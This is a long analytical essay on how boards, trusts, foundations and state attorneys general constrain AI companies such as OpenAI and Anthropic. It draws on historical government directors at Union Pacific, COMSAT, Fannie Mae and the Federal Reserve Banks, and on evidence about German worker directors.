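Courts have mostly treated government directors like other directors. In 1974 the Supreme Court said that the federal directors of Conrail, a freight railway, had the same job as the others, to make a profit for the shareholders. In 1995 it contrasted Conrail with the passenger railway Amtrak, whose charter sets public goals. Froomkin objects that appointing public directors would be pointless if they had no special duty to the public, but he found no body of law to guide them when their two duties conflict. Elson and Goossen (2016) argue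 that a government director disrupts the work of the other directors and makes ordinary investors trust the board less.

OpenAI and Anthropic have partly dealt with this problem by becoming public benefit corporations, which gives some legal protection to a director who votes to delay a profitable model. But the other directors have the same duty to balance profit and public benefit, and they can weigh the two differently.

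Directors also depend on the papers they are given. Jerry Breslow, whose office served COMSAT's board, said in an interview for COMSAT History that he prepared or helped prepare the directors' papers and edited them, while his staff compiled them and kept the minutes. Most companies work like this, so management usually decides how a question reaches the board. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, gives directors a right to inspect a company's records for purposes related to their role. A non-voting observer has only the access the company agrees to.

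Public-interest directors who find something alarming may not be free to tell the public, or even the body that appointed them, because directors must keep the company's secrets. Froomkin thinks this conflict is sharpest when the company has a lawsuit or a contract with the government. The charter can settle the matter in advance by requiring these directors to report to a named official, as Congress did at the Union Pacific railway.

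Finally, it matters which decisions reach the full board. The Union Pacific's board let an executive committee use all the board's powers between meetings. That committee agreed to share the company's bridge over the Missouri River with another railway, and the full board, with its five government directors, never formally approved the contract. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the contract anyway in *Union Pacific Railway Company v. Chicago, Rock Island and Pacific Railway* (1896), holding that the government directors "had the same powers as the other directors and no more". In Froomkin's view, the delegation had excluded the government directors.

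### Three votes in eleven

Suppose a board has 11 members, three of them public-interest directors who always vote together, and six votes carry a motion. The three decide the result only when three, four or five of the other eight members are in favour. If six or more are in favour, the motion passes even if the three oppose it, and if two or fewer are, it fails even with their support.

If the eight vote independently and each is equally likely to vote either way, there are 256 equally likely combinations of votes. Exactly three vote in favour in 56 of these, four in 70 and five in 56, a total of 182. So the three directors, with 27% of the seats, would decide the outcome 71% of the time.

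That figure depends almost entirely on the eight voting independently, as the table shows.

| How the other eight vote | Votes needed | What the three can do together |
|---|---|---|
| Each independently, at even odds | 6 | Decide 182 of 256 cases (71%) |
| Five as a bloc, the other three independently | 6 | Decide 1 case in 8 (12.5%) |
| All eight together | 6 | Decide nothing |
| All eight together | 9 | Block any motion, but pass none alone |

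Real boards are probably closer to the second and third rows than to the first, because directors read the same papers and the same people often chose most of the directors. Boards do sometimes split when the stakes are high. Four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, and he would have stayed if one of them had voted the other way. But a plan for public oversight shouldn't depend on the other directors disagreeing with each other.

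A nine-vote threshold lets the three directors block a decision even when the other eight agree. This veto is fragile, because the eight need to win over only one of the three. The company could also enlarge the board. If the threshold stayed at nine and the board grew to 15 members, 12 of them on management's side, those 12 could pass a decision without any of the three.

Much also depends on what happens when a motion fails. If releasing a model requires nine votes, three directors can block the release. If the chief executive may release models unless nine directors object, those three need six more votes to stop a release.

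A charter could avoid most of these problems by requiring two of the three public-interest directors to consent to certain listed decisions, such as releasing a model above a given level of capability. Management could not then override them on these decisions by adding seats to the board, and even a single seat with a veto over releases would carry much more influence than three ordinary seats.

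### What government directors did at American companies

The Union Pacific used federal land and loans to build the eastern part of the first railway across the United States. From 1864 the President appointed five of its 20 directors. These five could not own shares in the company. They voted like the other directors and also reported to the Secretary of the Interior.

Neither prevented a major fraud. Between 1864 and 1867, the railway's executives hired a construction company they owned, Crédit Mobilier, and overcharged for the work. A federal commission later put the insiders' profit at $23.3 million. They also sold cheap shares to members of Congress. One buyer, James Brooks, was both a sitting congressman from New York and a government director of the railway, meant to represent the public interest. He obtained his shares in his son-in-law's name, and the House of Representatives censured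 him in 1873.

Honest government directors could lose influence more simply, by being left out. Froomkin cites a 1965 *Harvard Law Review* article on COMSAT by Herman Schwartz, who described private directors holding board and committee meetings without inviting the government directors, and not consulting them about mergers, dividends or debt. COMSAT was then too new to have much of a record, so these examples come mainly from older companies. They suggest that a public-interest director needs an enforceable right to attend meetings and see papers, as well as a vote.

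COMSAT's three presidentially appointed board seats began as a political compromise. Lee Loevinger, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, told COMSAT History that the bill was close to an impasse in the Senate when he suggested that the President appoint some of the directors. He thought this probably did as much as anything to break the deadlock. The section of the act that reserved the seats gave their holders no veto or separate duties, and the other 12 directors could outvote them.

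Critics of reserved seats could take this as proof that such seats mainly make a private company look acceptable. But Congress combined COMSAT's reserved seats with regulation. The same act required the company to get the Federal Communications Commission's approval for its satellite system's technical characteristics, for borrowing and for issuing more shares after the first sale. It also barred any one carrier from voting for more than three directors, so the telephone giant AT&T could not fill all six of the carriers' seats. These rules probably limited the company more than the three directors appointed by the President did.

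At Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, the President appointed five of the 18 directors and private shareholders elected the rest. The law reserved at least three of the President's five seats for people from home building, mortgage lending and real estate, all industries that benefited from Fannie Mae's business. A 1992 law added a reserved seat for someone with a background in consumer or community groups or in housing for poorer families, but industry still had more guaranteed seats than consumers among the President's appointees.

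The company also gave its presidential directors shares under a special plan, to "reinforce the mutuality of interest" between them and the stockholders. Froomkin points out that this could lead them to put stockholders ahead of the public, whose interests were very different. Investors assumed that the government would rescue Fannie Mae, so it could borrow cheaply, and it didn't have to pass all the savings on to home buyers. President George W. Bush stopped filling the five presidential seats in 2004. In 2008 the government took control of Fannie Mae as mortgage losses threatened to ruin it. Nobody can say whether better directors would have prevented that, but paying the presidential directors in shares removed one reason to expect them to try.

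For about a year, the Secretary of Housing and Urban Development sat on the board of Freddie Mac, Fannie Mae's rival, while the Secretary's department regulated the company. According to Froomkin, the department issued no rules affecting Freddie Mac during that year because it thought doing so would be inappropriate. The government gained one vote on the board but stopped using its much stronger power to make rules. This is good evidence against seating the head of an agency on the board of a company that the agency oversees.

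The 12 regional Federal Reserve Banks, which carry out much of the US central bank's work, have the most elaborate arrangement. Hackley (1970), in *Should Requirements with Respect to the Selection of Reserve Bank Directors*, describes it as a blend of governmental and private interests. Each bank has nine directors in three classes:

- Class A directors represent the commercial banks that own the Reserve Bank's stock, and those banks elect them.
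- Class B directors represent the public, but the same commercial banks elect them.
- Class C directors also represent the public, and the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors in Washington appoints them.

Commercial banks therefore choose six of the nine directors, including three of the six whose job is to represent the public. How much this matters depends on whether those three follow their job description or the banks that elected them. All nine directors oversee the Reserve Bank's management, and until 2010 all nine chose its president, subject to the Board of Governors' approval. The Board also has general supervision over the Reserve Banks, so the class C directors are not alone in protecting the public's interest.

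Eligibility rules for class C directors did not prevent an embarrassing conflict of interest at the New York Fed. Stephen Friedman, a class C director who chaired its board, was also a director and shareholder of Goldman Sachs. In September 2008 Goldman became a bank holding company supervised by the Federal Reserve, which made Friedman ineligible. The New York Fed asked for a waiver to let him stay, and he bought more Goldman shares while the request was pending. He resigned in May 2009, objecting that critics had portrayed his public service as improper. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 then ended class A directors' vote on Reserve Bank presidents. Congress kept the number of seats the same, and changing who votes on an important decision is probably the better kind of reform.

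### What worker directors changed in Germany

These American cases can't show what the companies would have done without their government directors. The best causal evidence on directors not chosen by shareholders concerns employees on German boards. Like public-interest directors, they are usually a minority and answer to someone other than the shareholders, though they are not outside representatives.

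German stock corporations have a supervisory board that appoints, monitors and dismisses the executives and often approves large investments. Until 1994, nearly all of these corporations had to let workers elect a third of the board. A reform then abolished this requirement for companies incorporated on or after 10 August 1994, unless they had more than 500 employees. Older companies had to keep their worker directors. The cutoff was a last-minute political compromise, so founders had little chance to plan around it.

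In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) compared companies incorporated in the two years before the cutoff with those incorporated in the two years after. They also used limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed, to check for other differences between older and younger firms. They found no sign that founders had delayed incorporating or chosen another legal form to avoid worker directors, or that the requirement had driven companies out of business.

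The worker directors had no measurable effect on wages. The estimates ranged from 0.4% to 2.3%, and the main comparisons ruled out an increase of more than 4%. Pay inequality within companies did not change either. Companies with worker directors had more capital, such as buildings and machinery, and if anything produced more per worker. The economists Jensen and Meckling had warned in an influential 1979 article that workers with power over a company would consume its assets and scare off investors.

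Other countries have had similar results. Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, report small positive effects on wages in Finland, where a 1991 law gave workers a right to representation at companies with at least 150 employees. Productivity there rose more clearly, perhaps because Finnish companies and workers could negotiate a softer arrangement based on sharing information. A study of large French companies also found modest effects, although French labour relations are much more hostile.

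Jäger and Schoefer's first explanation for the small effects is that shareholders can nearly always outvote worker directors, as the bloc does in the third row of the table above. They add that many European workplaces already consult workers informally, and that unions and labour law may already deal with the problems worker directors would otherwise address.

This evidence weakens the objection that boards with mixed loyalties end in deadlock. By most accounts, votes on German supervisory boards are usually unanimous. Worker directors may be persuading the others before a vote, or may be giving up when they expect to lose, and unanimous votes are consistent with either. The findings also cast doubt on the idea that a third of the seats is enough by itself to shift a company's priorities.

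The comparison with AI companies is loose, because it sets wages against safety and most of the German companies were small. Worker directors also have advantages that a public-interest director would lack. They know the company from the inside, workers elect them and unions offer them training. But German workers also have unions and works councils to press their case, whereas people worried about an AI model have few other ways to raise their concerns with the company. A public-interest director might therefore tell the board more that it doesn't already know than a worker director does, but would probably find it harder to act on that information.

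### Can a serving official join a board?

US law does not generally forbid federal officials to sit on outside boards, but it restricts their government work once they join. Section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for executive branch employees to take a substantial part in a government matter that affects their own financial interests or those of any organisation they serve as a director. An official who joins a board privately must therefore usually stay out of government decisions that would affect the organisation's finances, or get a waiver. Section 205 also generally prevents federal employees from representing an outside organisation before the government.

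Officials whom the government sends to a board can hardly recuse themselves from speaking for the government there, because that is part of their job. In 1996 the Justice Department concluded that section 208 generally barred officials from serving in this way unless they had a waiver or Congress had authorised it. This caused trouble for agencies that worked closely with scientific and professional societies. In 2013 the Office of Government Ethics created an exemption for officials who serve on a nonprofit's board solely in their official capacity.

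The government could therefore probably use this exemption to place an official on the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, but it could not do so for the boards of Anthropic or OpenAI's for-profit company. Congress can write stricter rules for a particular company. For example, the Conrail provisions in *Title 45—Railroads* kept federal employees out of the company's appointed seats around the time of its sale, unless the public shareholders elected them.

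Paul Christiano was appointed to the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, apparently in a private capacity. He kept his job at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but neither he nor the Foundation presented him as the government's representative. If so, the 2013 exemption would not apply to him, and he would have to recuse himself from matters that posed a conflict of interest.

The OpenAI Foundation announced the recusal in a one-sentence footnote. In his work for the government, the recusal covers "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". That includes tests of other companies' models, which makes sense because a bad result for Anthropic could be good for OpenAI. The footnote mentions no limit on what he may do at OpenAI. It also doesn't mention general safety standards, but Section 208 can cover a policy aimed at a small, identifiable group of companies,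 so he might have to stay out of work on some of those standards too.

The arrangement deals with the most obvious conflict, but it has a real drawback for the government because evaluating advanced models was a large part of Christiano's work there.

In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano said the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He thought OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He also wrote that joining the board did not mean he endorsed its safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

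By November the OpenAI board member was more worried. In a podcast interview reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he said that developers should stop improving their training algorithms "right now". He argued that their security was too weak to prevent theft and would take at least months, possibly a year, to fix. If the companies later slowed down for safety, he said, a rival could use the stolen methods to race ahead. He said he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board. An official representing the Trump administration on the board could hardly have made the same argument, since the President had warned AI companies that autumn not to slow down.

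Christiano's formal powers cover only part of what he wants. He has a vote on the Foundation's safety committee, whose remit includes weak security. A pause in algorithm research would be a matter of company strategy, and he can only observe the company board's discussions of that. He also has one of 11 votes on the Foundation's board, which can replace the company's directors. If the other ten members voted independently at even odds, his vote would decide about a quarter of the Foundation's decisions. If they voted together, it would decide none. He told the interviewer that a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but did not say what position any of them held.

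## Foundations and trusts that appoint the directors

A director in a reserved seat has to persuade colleagues whom someone else chose. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to avoid this problem by letting a body with no profit motive (the OpenAI Foundation and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, respectively) choose most or all of their directors. Each body could in principle replace a majority of the company's board, which is far more power than the President's three directors had at COMSAT. Much then depends on who chooses the members of these bodies, and for the most part the existing members do.

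### Why Anthropic put a trust above its board

Anthropic gave its reasons in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Like Bebchuk and Tallarita, it argued that the way companies choose and pay directors pushes them to put shareholders' money first. This does limited harm when the people a company affects can bargain with it, but more when they have never dealt with the company, as with factory pollution or a banking crisis. Anthropic thought that AI might cause greater harm of this kind than any earlier technology, and that laws had not caught up.

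Becoming a public benefit corporation solved only part of the problem for Anthropic, because the public still can't reward directors who weigh its interests or punish those who don't. Anthropic wanted the trust to do that. Directors appointed by trustees who own no shares in the company have less reason to fear disappointing shareholders.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the lawyers who drafted the trust, add a commercial reason in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They write that the founders believed Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales, so they needed a structure that still offered investors a profit. A trust that started by appointing one director out of five, and appointed more as time passed or the company raised money, was probably easier for investors to accept than a public official voting on every budget.

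Neither document compares the trust with seats for officials or consumer groups. But Anthropic's reasoning gives little support for a consumer seat, because the company counts customers among the people who can negotiate for themselves. A large company buying Claude for its staff can negotiate, but someone with a monthly subscription can only accept the terms or leave. The general public, whom Anthropic wanted the trust to protect, has no part in choosing the trustees.

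Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the serving trustees have elected new ones to one-year terms, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive as required. By late October 2026, only one of the original five, Neil Buddy Shah, remained. Another of the five was Paul Christiano, who then ran a nonprofit AI safety research group and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. None of the four current trustees made a career in AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

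Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (2026). He thinks the founders' role in choosing the first trustees might help preserve the company's mission, or might make the trustees less independent than they look.

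### What the OpenAI Foundation can do

OpenAI adopted a similar design in place of a stronger one. Until October 2025 its nonprofit controlled the management of the business, though press reports put its stake at only about 2%. The company first proposed to turn the nonprofit into a separate grant-making charity with no real control, but settled on an arrangement between the two after two state attorneys general demanded changes. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) examines the result in detail. Its four signatories, a former OpenAI employee and three people from advocacy groups, had campaigned against the original plan.

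The Foundation ended up richer but with less control. Its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the time. It also received a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would make the company worth roughly $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when the public might need caution. The concern seems fair, because the board that would gain from faster growth also oversees the committee that can delay a release.

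Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, but both it and the other shareholders can remove them. The other shareholders need a two-thirds vote to dismiss a director and can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

The Foundation's own shares protect its directors from dismissal, though not completely. It holds 26% of the votes, less than the third it would need to block a dismissal alone. On the October 2025 shareholdings, if every share voted, the other shareholders would need about 90% of their combined votes to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes, which would be impossible without Microsoft. But OpenAI keeps needing money, and each new issue of shares can reduce the Foundation's portion. If its share of the votes fell to 15%, the others would need only 78% of theirs.

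A bigger weakness is that nine of the Foundation's 11 board members also sit on the company's board, so they are judging themselves when the Foundation judges the company's directors. Not For Private Gain argues that if their main loyalty is to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire directors does almost nothing for the mission. It would mostly protect the sitting directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law who spoke to Stokel-Walker, thinks the settlement is stronger than OpenAI's first proposal, but she says of directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

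On safety and security decisions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company. The Foundation also has a right to the information it needs, including access to the company's research, models and employees.

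These powers are real, but they do not clearly cover other decisions where profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying. OpenAI set out the committee's powers partly in a September 2024 document that it had not published when Not For Private Gain appeared. The committee also does not make the first decision on a release. Stokel-Walker explains that an internal group of OpenAI staff assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and that Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough. A release therefore goes ahead unless the committee steps in, which relies on part-time directors to notice a problem in time.

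The Foundation also lost the power to govern artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI had promised the nonprofit this power and once treated it as central to its purpose. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded such systems, so the nonprofit could have kept them off the market. The new terms removed both the promise and the exclusion, and the Foundation now has only its general powers over safety and appointments.

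### Anthropic's trust after the share sale

Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026. Its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes five classes of shares whose voting rights are largely unrelated to their economic rights.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, up to 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
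| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders, with 50.1% of the vote, decide who fills the other three seats, so ordinary investors elect none. Anthropic warned these investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. The founders own roughly a tenth of the company, according to figures in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings,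 which will not reduce their control.

If most of the founders can't agree on how to use their special share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the public's shares. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The trust's share has no end date, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

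The trust has a majority only when the trustees have filled all four seats, which they had not done by early October 2026. The trustees also do not run the company themselves. The right that loops found in the pre-sale certificate of incorporation was mainly one of advance notice, not a veto, although *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), Bilanz's German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, credits the trust with the power to block important company decisions. Frazier found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires management to let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. OpenAI's committee has a clearer right to stop such a release.

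The rules for changing Anthropic's trust matter as much as the trust's powers. Under the 2023 terms, the trustees could make changes with the agreement of the stockholders. Until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, they could also make changes with the agreement of the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe", because nobody gets such an experiment right the first time. The required supermajority rose as the trust gained power, but neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave the figures.

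In October 2026, loops found no such override in the certificate and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Mowshowitz reads the later prospectus as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported that the employees' shares would serve as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, which is consistent with his reading. If Mowshowitz is right, the trustees oversee the work of most of the people who can overrule them.

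No regulator or consumer group has a formal role in choosing Anthropic's trustees or approving their decisions under the terms Anthropic has made public. OpenAI has slightly more outside oversight, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise the Foundation as a charity, but neither they nor any consumer organisation chooses its directors.

### How OpenAI's board lost in November 2023

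OpenAI's nonprofit board had more legal power in 2023 than either body has today. It controlled the whole business, and investors had no vote. Four directors, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, dismissed Altman on 17 November. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples.

Over the weekend the directors negotiated with Altman about his return, then appointed someone else as interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars but had no seat on the board, responded by offering jobs to Altman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned. Many employees stood to make money from a planned share sale that the dismissal had put at risk.

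Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed these events for the new board. It found that a breakdown of trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products, had led to Altman's dismissal. The directors had acted within their powers, it found, but had moved fast, without warning the main people affected or giving Altman a chance to respond. Because the directors were not trying to stop a dangerous model, the episode is weaker evidence than it first seems about whether a board can do so. They also made mistakes that a better-prepared board could avoid, such as failing to explain their decision to the staff.

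It is still strong evidence that staff and investors can undo a board's lawful decision. Having a foundation or trust appoint the directors does not change that, because employees can still walk out, and they now have even more money at stake.

A repeat of 2023 would be harder in some ways. Two-thirds of OpenAI's shareholders now have a legal way to remove directors, which they lacked then. At Anthropic, if Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, founders and employees who wanted to reinstate a dismissed chief executive might not need to make threats, because they could overrule the trust by voting.

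Staff are less likely to resign over a release delayed by a few weeks than over the sacking of a popular chief executive. That is a good reason to give an outside body a specific power over releases, as OpenAI has done, as well as the power to replace the leadership. But the chief executive can still make a halt difficult, for example by telling investors that the committee is handing the market to a rival.

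### Five signs to watch at OpenAI

Not For Private Gain ended its November 2025 statement with five indicators of whether OpenAI was taking its new structure seriously. A year later OpenAI had clearly met one of them, and the other four are hard to judge from outside the company.

- **Directors who keep their two roles apart.** In November 2025 all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and by September 2026 it was all but two. The group wanted OpenAI to report publicly on how these directors manage their divided loyalties. The overlap has hardly changed, and how they handle it in the boardroom is unclear.
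- **A new, independent Foundation director with relevant expertise.** Christiano's appointment in September 2026 meets this one, even though he once worked at OpenAI. It also met a deadline, since OpenAI had agreed to have a second Foundation-only director within a year.
- **An independent and qualified chief executive for the Foundation.** The group argued that Altman should be ineligible. Whether OpenAI has met this indicator is unclear. Even a well-chosen chief executive would answer to a board on which nine of 11 members also help to run the company.
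- **Staff and money for the safety committee.** Part-time directors can't check thousands of employees by themselves, so the group asked for full-time staff and paid experts. At least three of the committee's four members have demanding jobs elsewhere. It is unclear how much help they have.
- **More openness.** The group asked for the terms of the warrant, the unpublished 2024 document on the committee's powers, and OpenAI's plan for keeping an old promise. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that is close to building artificial general intelligence, and to help it instead. OpenAI must now publish a report on its mission at least once a year. In November 2026, however, Aprill still found it "really hard to know how well a company is governed", because companies don't have to disclose much.

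The clearest success was an appointment that OpenAI had agreed to make by a fixed date. Outsiders struggle to check the indicators that depended more on the company's goodwill, which is a reason to put deadlines and disclosure requirements into any such agreement.

### Whether the structures change what companies do

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, is the most direct attempt to answer this. It compares the legal forms and conduct of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation. OpenAI started as a nonprofit, became a company that capped its investors' profits, and is now a public benefit corporation. Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation with its trust. If legal form made a large difference, Google should have behaved noticeably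 worse than the other two.

Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, found that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and settle conflicts in favour of their finances. She argues this is because advanced AI costs so much that every developer has to keep raising money, whatever its charter commits it to. In the announcement of the report, *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), she adds that plans to sell shares to the public increase this pressure.

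OpenAI's history supports her. In a reorganisation that made the company more attractive to investors, its nonprofit lost control of the business and the public lost the profits above the cap. Anthropic's finances support her less clearly. Lévesque cites an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the money it had raised. A company with that much cash can afford to delay a product for a while, even with large bills for computing power ahead.

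Her comparison is good reason to doubt that structure is enough by itself. It is weaker evidence that structure has no effect, because nobody knows what OpenAI would have done over the past decade as an ordinary company. Three firms competing for the same customers, chips and staff would probably behave alike in many ways even if their boards wanted different things.

The companies say these structures matter most in rare, extreme situations. Anthropic argued in 2023 that safety and commercial success usually support each other, so the trust would seldom need to interfere. The trust's job is to make sure that leaders test future models for catastrophic risks, or protect the models from theft by governments, even if a rival gets to market first. OpenAI can point to the directors' duty to ignore profit on safety questions and to a committee whose chair has no vote on the company's board. Both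 companies could add that directors may behave better simply because they know they can be removed.

This is plausible, but it makes the structures hard to test. A trust that never intervenes may be an effective deterrent, or it may be powerless. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. In 2023, Anthropic called its own trust an experiment and wrote that it was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate".

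If structure alone is too weak, someone has to be able to enforce the mission, and part of Lévesque's report covers ways to do that. Few people outside these companies can do so now, and Claude users and neighbours of data centres are not among them. Attorneys general can take the OpenAI Foundation's directors to court. Under the 2023 terms of Anthropic's trust, the company can enforce the trustees' duties, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough.

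Anthropic's share sale may have given consumer organisations another way to influence the company. Delaware lets shareholders sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance profit with its public purpose. At a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, and a well-funded consumer organisation could buy that much. Winning would be difficult because the law protects a decision if the directors were informed and had no personal interest in it, unless no sensible person would have approved it.

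## Government power from outside the institution

Governments can influence AI research without taking a seat on a board. Officials can sue a company, hold a special share in it, inspect its work or make rules for the whole industry. Nearly all of these powers limit research but leave its direction to the company. A court might forbid OpenAI to test hacking agents on computers that can reach the internet, but it would not tell OpenAI to work on new medicines. The objection that outsiders lack technical knowledge is weaker against limits, because an official has to know what is dangerous to set a limit, but would also have to know what is promising to choose a direction.

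### How two attorneys general changed OpenAI's plan

A charity's beneficiaries are usually too scattered to watch over it, so American states give that job to their attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the beneficiaries of any nonprofit incorporated there. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Kathy Jennings, the elected attorney general of a state of about a million people, therefore bargained with OpenAI on behalf of everyone. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that operate or hold assets in his state, wherever they are incorporated.

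Jennings began her review in October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to turn itself into a for-profit company. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the plan, and worked with Bonta. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. The two offices then spent months negotiating what that control would include.

Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California organisations including charities, civil rights groups, labour advocates and foundations, also put pressure on the attorneys general. For more than a year it argued that they should make OpenAI hand its charitable assets to an independent nonprofit, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect those assets. OpenAI's formal rebuttal to him, *Response to Petition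 for Attorney General Action* (2025), accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions".

The coalition calls itself one of the driving forces behind California's investigation and OpenAI's retreat. That is plausible, but nobody can isolate its effect, because Jennings was already reviewing the plan, Elon Musk was suing to stop it, and the Not For Private Gain group was also campaigning against it.

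The two offices dropped their objections in October 2025 in return for the Foundation's powers over directors and safety. California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which Bonta's office and OpenAI signed, also gives the state several ways to keep watch:

- Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of one of the Foundation's committees twice a year.
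- The Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change in who controls the company, a change to the company's mission, a cut in its own right to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California.
- The attorney general can hire experts to review these decisions, and the Foundation must pay their reasonable costs.
- OpenAI must send the attorney general the contract that sets out the safety committee's right to approve company decisions, and warn him of any important change to the committee's authority.

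These are mostly rights to information. If Bonta disliked a proposed change of control, 21 days' notice would give him time to object or go to court, but the agreement gives him no veto. OpenAI also doesn't have to tell him before it starts a research project or releases a model.

Bonta was bargaining for California's economy as well as for the charity. The first promise in the agreement is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state, and the preamble discusses jobs and tax revenue at length. He listed that promise beside the ones on safety and charitable assets in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). His interest in keeping OpenAI in California gives the company some leverage over him if it can threaten to leave.

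### What the coalition did not get

The coalition had asked for the nonprofit's assets to be independently valued and governed. The San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up* reports that the coalition commended Bonta for listening but still had concerns on both points. Moelis advised Jennings on the price, while Bonta's agreement relies on information from OpenAI, including the company's assurance that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit.

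The coalition's model for governance was Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that started as a nonprofit. Blue Cross moved its assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) explains that such deals created charities with boards separate from the companies that had produced the money. The attorneys general let OpenAI's two boards overlap, but required directors who sit on both to take annual training on their separate duties. The company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers provide this training.

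The Blue Cross model would have made the Foundation more independent, but it might have taken the Foundation out of AI research. The health foundations give money away, and nobody expects them to decide what an insurer covers. An independent charity with 26% of OpenAI's shares, but no right to appoint directors or halt a release, would have had little say over research. A separate board with the Foundation's current powers would have been better than either the Blue Cross model or the current arrangement.

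Taking part exposed some of the groups to legal demands. As part of its legal fight with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits, including the San Francisco Foundation, for internal messages about their organising and funding, and looked for links to him. Advocates saw the subpoenas as intimidation. A state justice department can deal with such demands far more easily than a small charity. Another member of the coalition, PICO California, accepted a $450,000 grant from the OpenAI Foundation and said it would stay in the coalition.

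### Enforcing the agreement

Only OpenAI and Bonta's office signed the California agreement, so the coalition cannot enforce it. The agreement sets no fines, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end it without the other's consent. Not For Private Gain notes that the attorneys general can also use charity law against the Foundation's directors, for example if the safety committee allows a dangerous release for commercial reasons. An attorney general would then have to prove that the reasons were commercial, which would be hard without the committee's confidential records.

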